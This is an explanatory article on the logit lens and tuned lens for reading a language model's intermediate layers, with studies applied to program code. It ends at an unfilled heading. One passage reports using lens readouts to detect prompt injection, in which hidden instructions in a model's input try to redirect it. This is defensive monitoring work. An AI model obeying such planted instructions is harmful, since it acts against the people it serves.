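# The logit lens and its alternatives: why readouts of intermediate layers look noisy on program code

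## How hidden states become words, and the logit lens of 2020

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting a large language model partway through its computation. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and converts its internal numbers into a prediction of the next word only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that same conversion to the numbers from a middle layer and prints the resulting words. This requires no training and very little computing. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020, using GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before.

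People who try the logit lens hoping to glimpse what the model was working out often get pieces of words, punctuation marks and common filler instead. Program code has a reputation as a bad case. Later techniques, including the tuned lens of 2023 and the Jacobian lens of 2026, aim to get more from the same hidden states. To judge whether code deserves its reputation, one needs to know how a model turns hidden states into words, because some of the apparent noise begins there.

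### Text becomes tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The model's predictions come from the same list, so a logit lens applied to GPT-2 can print only those entries.

GPT-2's tokenizer gets its list of tokens from an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) illustrates it with the string aaabdaaabac. The pair aa is the most frequent, so the algorithm replaces it with a new symbol, Z, which gives ZabdZabac. Next it replaces ab with Y, which gives ZYdZYac, and then ZY with X, which gives XdXac. The string has shrunk from eleven symbols to five, while the vocabulary has grown from four entries to seven. A real tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeats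 this step tens of thousands of times over a large body of text.

Strings become tokens based on how frequent they are, regardless of meaning. GPT-2 encodes the number 127 as one token but 677 as two, and it splits the word "Tokenization" into two tokens. Karpathy and Turgutlu call the splitting of numbers largely arbitrary. They also blame tokenization for some of GPT-2's trouble with Python.

What happens to Python is easy to see in Hugging Face's *Training a new tokenizer from an old one*, a course page from the company that hosts many of the world's open models. It runs GPT-2's tokenizer on a small function that adds two numbers. Here are the first and last lines of that function, with ␣ for a space and ↵ for a line break (tokenizer printouts usually show these as Ġ and Ċ):

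```
def | ␣add | _ | n | umbers | ( | a | , | ␣b | ): | ↵
␣ | ␣ | ␣ | ␣return | ␣a | ␣+ | ␣b
```

The first three spaces of the four-space indentation take up three tokens, and the fourth is part of the `return` token. The function's name, `add_numbers`, is split into four tokens, two of which (`n` and `umbers`) mean nothing alone. In the function's English description, "Add the two numbers", the word "numbers" is a single token. The vocabulary has an entry for "numbers" with a space in front and evidently none for the bare word, which seldom follows an underscore in ordinary English.

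Brackets, indentation, keywords and pieces of identifiers are all surface tokens, meaning they belong to the form of the text. By a simple count, 20 of the 36 tokens in the whole function, including its description, contain only whitespace, punctuation or an operator. Hugging Face then trained a new tokenizer on Python functions from public repositories. It learned single tokens for whole levels of indentation, kept `numbers` in one piece and needed only 27 tokens for the same function, 12 of which are still whitespace, punctuation or operators. One tiny function proves nothing about code in general, but it suggests that a better tokenizer reduces the number of these tokens without eliminating them. Even the Python tokenizer splits the variable name `input_size` into three tokens.

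This matters for the logit lens because the model predicts the next token at every position, including the three blank ones. At the position of `n`, the correct next token is `umbers`, so a readout (the ranked list of tokens that a method produces) with `umbers` at the top is correct there, even though it looks meaningless.

### The running sum inside the model

After tokenization, the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers stored in the token's row of a table. The model adds information about the token's position to the vector, then passes it through a series of layers. The largest GPT-2 uses vectors of 1,600 numbers and has 48 layers.

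Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at `return` can pick up something about the arguments `a` and `b` from earlier in the text. The second part, called an MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. The important thing is what the layer does with the results. It doesn't replace the old vector with a new one. It adds to it:

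```
h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention update of layer ℓ) + (MLP update of layer ℓ)
```

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, the vector that the model holds at one token position. It equals the original token vector plus every update up to and including layer ℓ. This running sum is usually called the residual stream, and a hidden state is its value at a given layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the residual stream as a shared channel that every part of the model reads from and writes to.

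Between the first layer and the last, the vector at each position has to change from representing the current token to predicting the next one. At the opening bracket in the function above, it starts by representing `(` and should end by predicting `a`.

### From the last hidden state to a prediction

After the final layer the model takes three more steps, and these are the steps that the logit lens reuses.

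It first normalises the vector. In GPT-2 this means subtracting the vector's average from each of its numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a scale and a shift that the model learned for each dimension. Then it multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row gives a score that measures how well the vector lines up with that token's direction. These scores are the logits that give the lens its name. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors, while many other models learn a separate matrix for each step.

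Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities about 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

### The logit lens, step by step

To use the logit lens, one runs the model on some text as usual and saves the hidden state at the layer and position of interest. Then one sends that saved vector straight to the end:

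```
logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(h_ℓ) )
```

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the readout is the most probable token or, say, the ten most probable. Doing this for every layer and position gives a grid with a token in each cell, with the text running along the bottom and the layers stacked above it.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the logit lens formula in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The model's output is W_U times the normalised sum of h_ℓ and the updates from all later layers. Setting those updates to zero gives the logit lens. The readout at layer 20 is therefore what the model would predict if layers 21 and up contributed nothing.

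The logit lens skips the layers after layer ℓ but keeps the final normalisation, which is part of the output step. The unembedding matrix was trained on normalised vectors, and a raw hidden state may have quite a different scale. In the three-token example, doubling the length of the vector that reaches the matrix changes the logits to 6, 2 and 0. The first token's probability rises from 84 to 98 per cent, though the vector still points in the same direction. Without normalisation, a comparison of the model's confidence at layers 10 and 40 would partly be a comparison of vector lengths.

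Normalisation matters less for the order of the tokens. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change the ranking, and Belrose and colleagues note that someone who only wants the top tokens can sometimes omit the normalisation, provided that the averages are already centred. The learned scales can change the ranking because they stretch some dimensions more than others, so one has to fold them into the matrix first. The formula appears both with and without normalisation. Barez and colleagues write it as W_U h, without normalisation, which they also omit from their equations for the layers for simplicity.

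One more tool is needed, a way to measure how far a middle layer's prediction is from the final one. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a final distribution p and a lens distribution q it is

```
KL(p || q) = sum over all tokens of  p(token) · log( p(token) / q(token) )
```

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and grows as q gives too little probability to tokens that p favours. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. If p is the 84, 11 and 4 per cent from before, and q gives each of the three tokens one third, the divergence is about 0.83 bits. Swapping p and q gives about 1.06 bits. The KL divergence therefore isn't a distance in the everyday sense, and the choice of direction can change the results, as nostalgebraist soon discovered.

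### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

For the main example, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The middle layers produced legible guesses, though this wasn't guaranteed, and the guesses tended to improve in stages from earlier to later layers. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as the token "Garland". Next came shallow guesses, which were words of the right grammatical type or register, and then better ones. Not every position went through all the stages.

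Some of the wrong guesses make sense in context. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at a middle layer and a comma at the final layer, while the actual next word was "billion". After "an aut", the start of "an autoregressive", it gave `oreceptor` at first and the correct `oregressive` at later layers. `oreceptor` looks like noise on its own, but joined to the preceding token it makes "autoreceptor", a biology term and a reasonable guess if the model has so far computed only that a technical term comes next.

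By the middle of the network, the token GPT-2 would finally predict usually ranked near the top of the readout, even if not first. Nostalgebraist found exceptions. One was a sentence that contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say", which makes "plasma" the obvious next word. GPT-2 did predict it, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers. Another was a passage that repeated itself many times, where readouts from the lower half of the network showed no sign of the pattern.

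Nostalgebraist was most surprised that the current token was almost never the top decoded token in GPT-2, even after the first layer. Each vector starts as the current token and ends as a prediction of the next, so one would expect the decoded output to shift gradually from one to the other across the layers. Measured by KL divergence from the final output, the vectors instead jumped far from the input in the first layer, then moved smoothly towards the final output. Nostalgebraist took this to mean that GPT-2 converts its input into a prediction at once and refines it in the remaining layers.

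Readers of the write-up objected that KL divergence is asymmetric and suggested measuring it from the input instead. On that measure, the jump remained but was much smaller. The current token often ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of some 50,000 tokens, which is too low to appear in a readout but much higher than chance would explain. The first "plasma" in the example stayed especially well preserved, perhaps because it is a rare word that later positions may need to copy. The ranks of three commas in a single passage changed across the layers in quite different ways. So the input seldom appears in GPT-2's readouts, but traces of it remain in the hidden states.

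This also doesn't hold for every model. Belrose and colleagues found that in two later open models, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Someone using the lens to read code in such a model would see many brackets merely because the code contained brackets.

Progress towards the answer also looks less smooth when measured over a large amount of text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the logit lens to three families of models, including GPT-2, on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. They measured the KL divergence between each layer's readout and the final prediction. It hardly fell through roughly the first half of the layers, then fell steeply. They suggest that the first half builds up information about the text and the second half turns it into a prediction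 of the next token. As evidence, they cite "prediction neurons", single units in the MLPs that raise the scores of particular tokens. These begin to appear around the midpoint and are densest about 85 per cent of the way through the layers.

A measurement of that size should count for more than a few vivid passages. If Lad and colleagues are right, the logit lens shows little in the first half of a model because the hidden state does not yet contain much of a prediction, whatever else it may contain. They also warn that an average over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token. This matters for code, where the predictions of an easily predicted closing bracket and of the first letter of a new variable name may well develop very differently across the layers.

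### Why it works at all

The logit lens was not guaranteed to give readable output at intermediate layers. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer first rotate the vector into new coordinates. This model would lose no information and make identical final predictions, but the logit lens would print gibberish at every layer except the last.

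Real models mostly avoid this, mainly because of the running sum. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so the coordinates stay the same unless the layers learn to change them. Nostalgebraist suggested weight decay as a second reason. This common training rule penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones, so the model approaches its answer gradually. The hidden state a few layers from the end is therefore the final hidden state minus a few updates, and it already contains much of what the unembedding matrix will respond to.

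Belrose and colleagues found some direct evidence for this picture in a model called Pythia 6.9B. They compared each layer's update with the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would make the model's predictions worse. If layers improve the prediction bit by bit, the updates should point the opposite way, and at every layer they did at least 95 per cent of the time. The effect is weak, with a cosine similarity (a measure of alignment that runs from −1 to 1) never larger than 0.05 in size, but random vectors with as many dimensions as the hidden state would align far less.

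Experiments that remove or swap layers provide further evidence. Belrose and colleagues removed the layers of the same model one at a time and found that the first was crucial, but losing any other barely hurt performance. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from eight models and also swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the altered models kept between 72 and 95 per cent of their original accuracy, and swapping did less harm than deleting. It's hard to see how a layer could function in its neighbour's place unless the two used much the same coordinates. Lad and colleagues suspect that the additive design is partly responsible for the models' robustness, though they didn't isolate the cause.

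These experiments support only limited conclusions because they mostly compare a layer with its neighbours. Forty small shifts, each harmless on its own, can still add up to a large one. Lad and colleagues also measured the size of what each MLP adds and found that it grows with depth and peaks in the final layers, so a hidden state from two thirds of the way up has yet to receive some of the biggest contributions. The plain logit lens fails on the GPT-Neo models, which shows that the argument from the running sum describes only a tendency.

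### Decoding a word is not catching the model using it

Even a legible readout doesn't show that the model uses the decoded token. If the lens shows "million" at layer 30, the hidden state lines up well with the direction for "million" in the unembedding matrix, but later layers may not use that information. Barez and colleagues frame this as a difference between correlation and cause, because a decoded token is at most information that one could recover from the hidden state, and the lens doesn't test what role, if any, that information plays in the computation. It could be left over from an earlier step. Testing whether it matters requires removing or altering that component of the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

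The logit lens always produces a ranked list of tokens, because multiplying the unembedding matrix by any vector, even a random one, gives every token a score. A top token is therefore not by itself evidence that the hidden state contained a word-like thought at that point. A hidden state can also hold plenty of information that doesn't line up with any single token, so a lot may be going on even when the readout is poor, as nostalgebraist acknowledged from the start.

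This makes readouts on code ambiguous, because the same token can appear for different reasons. A closing bracket at the top of a readout from layer 30 may be an early, correct prediction of the next token. In a model like BLOOM, it may instead repeat a bracket the model has just read. It may also be what the unembedding matrix returns for a vector that has nothing to do with brackets.

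## Why raw projections misread earlier layers, and the tuned lens of 2023

The logit lens fails most clearly on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Belrose and colleagues ran an improved version of the lens on the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design all these models share, and got nothing readable before layer 21. Nostalgebraist had suggested this version in 2021 after noticing the problem with GPT-Neo. It sends each hidden state through the model's last layer before the unembedding matrix, which helps only partly. GPT-Neo predicts text well enough that its hidden state at layer 15 must contain the information the later layers use, so the problem is in how the unembedding matrix decodes that state.

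### A toy model with four tokens

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four tokens, `the`, `bank`, `river` and `(`, and its hidden states have only three numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the normalisation. The rows of the unembedding matrix are:

```
the    ( 0,  0,  2)
bank   ( 2,  0,  0)
river  ( 0,  2,  0)
(      (-1, -1,  0)
```

The text is "She paid the cheque into the", and the last layer outputs the hidden state (3, 1, 0). The model scores each token by multiplying each entry of the state by the matching entry of the token's row and adding the results. `bank` gets 6, `river` 2, `the` 0 and `(` −4. After softmax, `bank` has 98 per cent of the probability.

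At a middle layer, the model has already worked out `bank` but stores the result differently. Perhaps every hidden state at this layer, whatever the text, has an extra 4 in its third entry, which later layers subtract. The state is then (3, 1, 4), and `the` gets the highest score, 8, as it would at every position of every text.

Or perhaps this layer stores the first two entries after a quarter turn, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). This doesn't harm the model's final prediction, because training has adapted the later layers to the turned version. But the unembedding matrix isn't adapted to it, so applying that matrix directly to this layer gives the top score to `river`, which is unrelated to cheques.

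| Hidden state | `the` | `bank` | `river` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer: (3, 1, 0) | 0 | **6** | 2 | −4 |
| With the offset: (3, 1, 4) | **8** | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| With the rotation: (−1, 3, 0) | 0 | −2 | **6** | −2 |
| With both: (−1, 3, 4) | **8** | −2 | 6 | −2 |

With both faults, `bank` drops to about 0.004 per cent. Subtracting the offset alone would only put `river` on top. To get `bank` back one has to undo the rotation as well, and a matrix followed by a shift (an affine map) does both:

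```
A = [  0  1  0 ]      b = [  0 ]
    [ -1  0  0 ]          [  0 ]
    [  0  0  1 ]          [ -4 ]

A · (-1, 3, 4) + b  =  (3, 1, 4) + (0, 0, -4)  =  (3, 1, 0)
```

### Bias, rogue dimensions and drift

Belrose and colleagues found real counterparts to both faults. They call the first one bias, meaning the lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. To measure it, they averaged the lens's probabilities at one layer and the model's final probabilities over a large amount of text, then took the KL divergence between the two averages.

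For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the result was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Four bits means the tokens the model favours get, on a geometric average, one sixteenth of the probability they should, and five bits means one thirty-second. On the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits.

The 4 to 5 bits of bias come from how the logit lens reads a middle layer, not from the layer having less information about the text. A predictor that ignored the text and gave each token a probability equal to its average frequency in the model's output would have a bias of zero.

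Bias also means that a token's rise or fall across the layers doesn't reliably show that the model is revising its prediction. If the lens always gives `the` too much probability at layer 10, then the probability of `the` will fall later whatever the text is. Belrose and colleagues point out that someone who knew the direction of the bias could bet against the lens and make unlimited profit in expectation, which shouldn't be possible with a sensible sequence of beliefs.

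A second problem is that a few entries in the hidden state, called rogue dimensions, vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from that layer on. Since a token's score adds up contributions from every entry, one huge entry can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. The final normalisation doesn't fix this, because a huge entry also inflates the standard deviation by which the model divides the other entries. Rogue dimensions are unevenly spread over the layers, so a lens built for the last layer may rely on one that an earlier layer lacks, or the earlier layer may have one that the lens isn't built to handle.

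Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how much each entry of the hidden state varies over many tokens and which entries rise and fall together. When they removed the two rogue dimensions, the change between layers was smoother, and the further apart two layers were, the less their covariance matrices resembled each other. This representational drift is the toy model's rotation spread over many layers and thousands of dimensions. The covariance often changes sharply at the last layer, which is a problem for the logit lens because the unembedding matrix is trained only on that layer's output.

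### The tuned lens

The toy correction was easy because we knew the offset and the angle. In a real model nobody does, so Belrose and colleagues learn them from data. Their tuned lens puts one affine map in front of the logit lens at each layer:

```
tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ ) )
```

A_ℓ is a square matrix as wide as the hidden state, and b_ℓ is a vector. Belrose and colleagues call the pair the translator for layer ℓ. The updates that the logit lens leaves out may not average to zero, and b_ℓ can stand in for their average. A_ℓ corrects for the drift.

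Training keeps the language model's weights fixed and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ. The model runs on ordinary text, and at each position training compares its final distribution p with the lens's distribution q, then adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to lower KL(p || q). Every translator starts as the identity with no shift, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. The published recipe uses 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million tokens in total, and finished in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

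A translator is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the actual next word. If it were trained on the actual next word, it could learn to predict text in ways the model doesn't, and its readout would then reflect what the translator had learned rather than the model.

Belrose and colleagues also keep the unembedding matrix frozen, partly to save parameters. For the largest GPT-2, a new unembedding matrix would add about 80 million parameters per layer, compared with 2.6 million for a translator. When they tried training new unembedding matrices, the training needed more data and often ended with worse predictions.

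### How much it helps

On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and consistently predicted text better. It also produced readable guesses for GPT-Neo-2.7B well before layer 21.

The size of the gain depends on the model. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports layer-by-layer figures for a twelve-layer model over 204,800 tokens. After the first layer, the top token was right 3 per cent of the time with the logit lens and 9 per cent with the tuned lens. After the seventh, the figures were 11 and 19 per cent, and after the last, both were 39 per cent. The tuned lens adds six to eight percentage points at most layers, which is useful, but with either lens accuracy starts low and rises towards the end.

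In newer models, the tuned lens gives very different readouts from the logit lens. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They counted how often each lens's top token matched the model's final prediction. The logit lens matched at about 1 per cent of positions in the early layers, 3 to 10 per cent in the long middle stretch, and 30 to 50 per cent only in the last fifth or so of the layers. The tuned lens matched at between a fifth and a third of positions after the first layer, and at about 56 per cent in the middle stretch.

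Lad and colleagues think the early layers don't yet contain much of a prediction, while Lombardo and colleagues suggest that a good part of it is there and the logit lens fails to detect it. Both could be partly right, since many next tokens are easy to guess from the current token alone, and a lens can score well on those without showing that the model has understood the sentence.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output. They then removed the same directions from the running model, replacing each with its average value, and measured how much the final prediction changed. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction that mattered to the lens's output also mattered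 to the model's. But even directions that barely affected the lens's output had some effect on the model's, so the lens can miss information that the model uses.

### Common words in the early layers

Even with the tuned lens, early readouts are full of common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the published tuned lenses to four models, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia. In Pythia 6.9B, one of those ten was the top token more than 75 per cent of the time after the first layer, and about a third of the time after the last. Roughly 80 per cent of these early top tokens had changed by the last layer. Rarer tokens that ranked first after the first layer were almost always replaced.

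Gupta and colleagues interpret this as guessing. The first layers have little context, so the best guess is a common token, which later layers refine. Predictions of punctuation and function words also settle earlier on average than predictions of nouns and verbs.

Another reading is possible because of how the lens is trained. If the hidden state contained nothing useful to a translator, the translator would minimize the KL loss by outputting the model's average distribution, in which the same common tokens rank highest. So `the` at layer 1 may be the model's guess, or it may be the lens's default output when the hidden state provides no useful information.

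Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that the tuned lens tracks the model's own computation. While Pythia 6.9B answered multiple-choice questions with the options A to D, they replaced its hidden state at one layer with the state from a task whose answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but past a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". That depth closely matched the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top. This is good support for the tuned lens in the middle of the network, but it doesn't settle how to interpret a common word in the lens's output at layer 1.

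### The answer instead of the steps

The toy model shows a more basic limitation of the tuned lens. If the sentence is changed to "The land along the edge of the Thames is called the", the answer is still `bank`, but the model might first work out that the Thames is a river. If it does, and the middle layer again holds (−1, 3, 4), then `river` is an intermediate concept that the model works out on its way to the answer, rather than a misreading. An investigator would want to see it.

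Training doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The target is the final prediction, which is `bank` both times, so a translator that turns `river` into `bank` achieves a low loss in both. Drift, which the translator should correct, and reasoning, which it should show, are both differences between the middle layer and the last one, and the loss rewards removing either.

Each layer has only one translator for all text, so the translator can learn to jump from a step to an answer only where the two regularly occur together in the training data. Still, Barez and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens is designed to show what the model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing. They cite a 2026 comparison by the developers of the Jacobian lens, in which the tuned lens skipped intermediate steps more than the logit lens did.

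*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested both lenses as ways to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to push the model's output in some direction. Steering works better at some layers than at others. For five families of tasks in Gemma 2 2B, the study compared each lens's choice with the best layer found by trying all 26. The logit lens picked the best layer or one nearly as good in four families, while the tuned lens did so in one. On analogies, the tuned lens pointed to layer 21 when the best was 24, and steering at layer 21 had only 8 per cent of the effect it had at layer 24. The tuned lens tends to show a concept earlier, before it is in the form that the unembedding matrix can use, and steering needs that form. These results come from one small model, so they are limited evidence, and in a Qwen model the tuned lens did correct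 a false reading at the last layer that had distorted the logit lens's results.

Although the tuned lens is trained to copy the model's final output, its readouts at intermediate layers can be more accurate than that output. Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels, and accuracy measured through the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial sequences whose true next-token probabilities can be calculated. The tuned lens's readouts at intermediate layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's own output was. The suggested explanation is that late layers pull the prediction back towards what is normal in ordinary text.

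These results fit together if the translator learns what usually follows from a given hidden state and so predicts the routine steps. It can't predict unusual processing in the late layers, as with mislabelled examples or artificial sequences, so the earlier guess remains visible in those cases. Many of the intermediate steps one would like to observe are routine, so the translator would tend to hide them.

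Researchers still use the tuned lens for that purpose. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses it to find the "bridge entity" in two-part questions, such as the country when a question asks for the capital of the country where a landmark stands. The study trained tuned lenses for three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and looked for the entity's first token at every layer, because the token peaks at different layers in different questions. Finding the entity this way is informative, but because of how the lens is trained, failing to find it is weak evidence that the model never represented it.

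### Trained lenses on large models

A translator's size grows with the square of the model's width. For a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, one full translator per layer would come to 33.8 billion parameters. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, cut this down by restricting how far each translator may depart from the identity:

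```
A_ℓ = I + (α / r) · B · C
```

Here α is a fixed scale, B has only r columns and C has r rows. With a width of 4,096 and r set to 64, a translator needs about 3 per cent of the usual parameters. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 such lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, six for each layer plus two. These cover the attention and MLP parts as well as the residual stream. For the 405-billion-parameter model, they ran only eight training steps, to show that training is possible at that size.

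In their checks on the smallest GPT-2, the restricted lens and a full tuned lens agreed on the top token only 57 per cent of the time at the first layer, against 89 per cent at the last. Even a version of the restricted lens with as many parameters as the full lens, and a slightly lower KL divergence, chose the same top token only 79 per cent of the time on average over the layers. Two lenses that score equally well can therefore give different top tokens for about one hidden state in five, so a single surprising token may reflect the lens as much as the model.

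The lenses are still useful for tasks that draw on the whole pattern of readouts. Belrose and colleagues had shown that the way predictions develop across layers can reveal a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside its input. Their detector was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, though a simpler statistic computed from the hidden states did about as well. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the test on the 70-billion-parameter model. On one set of science questions, their lenses scored 0.80 and the logit lens scored 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

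They also tried to locate toxic language in an 8-billion-parameter model. Intervening on the kinds of component whose readouts contained the most toxic words tended not to reduce toxicity the most. The correlation was −0.43, but it is unreliable because it comes from only six kinds of component.

An affine map can also fail to help. *LatentLens* (2026) tested the tuned lens on four models that take images, at the positions that hold pieces of the picture. It made the readouts slightly easier to interpret in one model, by 1.8 percentage points, and did worse than the logit lens in the other three. This is likely because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which at an image position has little to do with what the picture shows.

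### Information that the unembedding matrix can't read

The logit lens sometimes shows no trace of information that the hidden state contains. Researchers usually demonstrate that the information is present with a probe, a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a known fact from hidden states.

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models that take video, sound and text. They asked questions about 500 film clips and put a false detail in some of the questions, such as calling a maroon shirt blue. Most of the models seldom objected. In three of them (OmniVinci, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5), the logit lens gave the correct answer almost no probability at any layer. Probes on the hidden states, however, identified with 83 to 99 per cent accuracy whether a question about the picture contained a false detail.

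That gap is smaller than it looks. A classifier given only the wording of the questions reached 73 per cent. The 99 per cent figure comes from Baichuan, where the signal is near its ceiling by layer 2, and Nguyen and colleagues leave that model out of part of their analysis. In the other two models, accuracy was about 79 per cent after they removed whatever was predictable from the text alone.

The logit lens figures are also odd. OmniVinci answers 75 per cent of the ordinary picture questions correctly, yet the correct letter's average probability on those questions never exceeded 0.5 per cent, even at the last layer, where the logit lens is the model's own output. Perhaps the model begins its answers with some other token. Nguyen and colleagues note that a tuned lens might show more, and they base their claim on the probes.

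The evidence from counting is more convincing. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) gave models short passages and asked questions such as how many cats each mentioned. In Qwen3-8B, a probe recovered the count almost perfectly from layer 2 onwards. The logit lens, even when restricted to the numbers 1 to 20, reached at most 42 per cent accuracy, at layer 26. The model's own answers were also poor, with accuracy ranging from near zero to 39 per cent depending on the prompt format.

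Garcia then compared the direction in which the model stores the count with the unembedding matrix's rows for number tokens. The cosine similarity never exceeded 0.032 in absolute value, about what random directions give, so the count direction is nearly at a right angle to all of these rows. As a check, the same comparison for the token the model was about to predict gave 0.115.

Longer rows also produce larger scores. In Qwen3-8B, the rows for digits are shorter than average, at about 1.46, while those for a space and a line break are about 1.84. At equal alignment, a line break therefore scores 26 per cent higher than a typical digit. When Garcia fed the matrix 10,000 random vectors, a digit never got the highest score.

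Doubling or tripling the length of the digit rows in the unembedding matrix, without changing their direction, raised the share of correct answers from zero to about 26 per cent, where it levelled off. The remaining errors came from the rows' direction. Retraining the nine digit rows, which changes both length and direction, raised the share to about 60 per cent. But the retrained model still got nothing right in free generation, so the unembedding matrix can't be the only obstacle.

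A tuned lens wouldn't necessarily recover the count either. It can make a badly aligned direction readable, but it is trained only to match the model's final prediction, which on these questions is usually something other than the count.

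## What the logit lens shows on program code: studies of 2024 and 2025

Garcia's counting passages were English prose, as was much of the other text that researchers had put through the two lenses. In 2024 and 2025, three groups applied the plain logit lens to program code. They found English words that describe what the code is about to do, but also whitespace and long stretches of layers where hardly any recognisable word had a noticeable probability. All three groups were studying how models process code rather than how legible the readouts are, so their results are only indirect evidence about code's reputation for noisy readouts.

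### English words inside Python

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a language model converts every kind of input into one shared internal format, processes it there, and converts the result into the required output form in the last layers. They expect this format to lie close to English words in a model trained mostly on English, so the logit lens should show English in the middle layers even when the input is Chinese, arithmetic or Python code. Earlier work had found this when Llama-2, an open model from Meta, processed other human languages.

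One of their examples is a Python program with two nested loops over the same list:

```
for idx, e in enumerate(numbers):
    for idx2, e2 in enumerate(numbers):
        if idx != idx2:
```

The last line skips the case where both loops have reached the same element. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-2 the program up to the last `numbers`, and the most prominent token at the intermediate layers was "except". They think the model was working toward an English continuation, roughly "for each number, except if it is the same one". The program actually continues with `):`, which closes the loop's header, and the condition comes on the following line. If they are right, the readout reflects the purpose of that line rather than the next token.

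That would make "except" a good example of an intermediate concept. But `except` is also the Python keyword that introduces error handling. The keyword would be out of place here, which favours the English reading, though the readout alone doesn't show which reading is correct.

A single hand-picked example is weak evidence, so Wu and colleagues also tested the idea on MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python programs. In a list such as `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`, Python separates the items with commas, while an English speaker would say "and" at some point. For all 6,923 commas inside lists, including those in the programs' tests, they compared the logit lens's probability for "and" with its probability for the actual next token at every layer. "And" was more probable in the middle layers, and the actual next token was more probable in the final layers. The words "or" and "not" stayed less probable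 than "and".

The choice of "or" and "not" is sensible because all three words are also Python operators, so a general tendency to decode Python operators would not explain the result. But the test has two weaknesses. First, "and" only has to rank above three other tokens, so it could pass from fiftieth place, behind dozens of brackets and blanks. Second, "and" is a more common word than "or" or "not", which matters because the logit lens can rank the same tokens highly whatever the text is.

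Wu and colleagues had this second problem elsewhere in the same work. They ran Llama-3 on sentences with known grammatical roles, such as agent (who does something) and recipient (who gets something). The lens almost always gave "agent" the highest probability, whatever the correct role was. The correct role ranked first only after they subtracted each role's average probability. A similar correction for the commas would compare "and" after a comma in a list with "and" at other places in a program, for example after an opening bracket.

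The comma result also differs from findings on human languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that nouns and verbs often pass through English at the middle layers, while small grammatical words seldom do in two of their four models. In their Dutch example, the word "en" ("and") appeared without the English "and" before it. It's a little odd that "and" appears for a comma in Python but not for the Dutch word that means "and". But the models differ, and the Dutch case is a single sentence.

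### Roles before values

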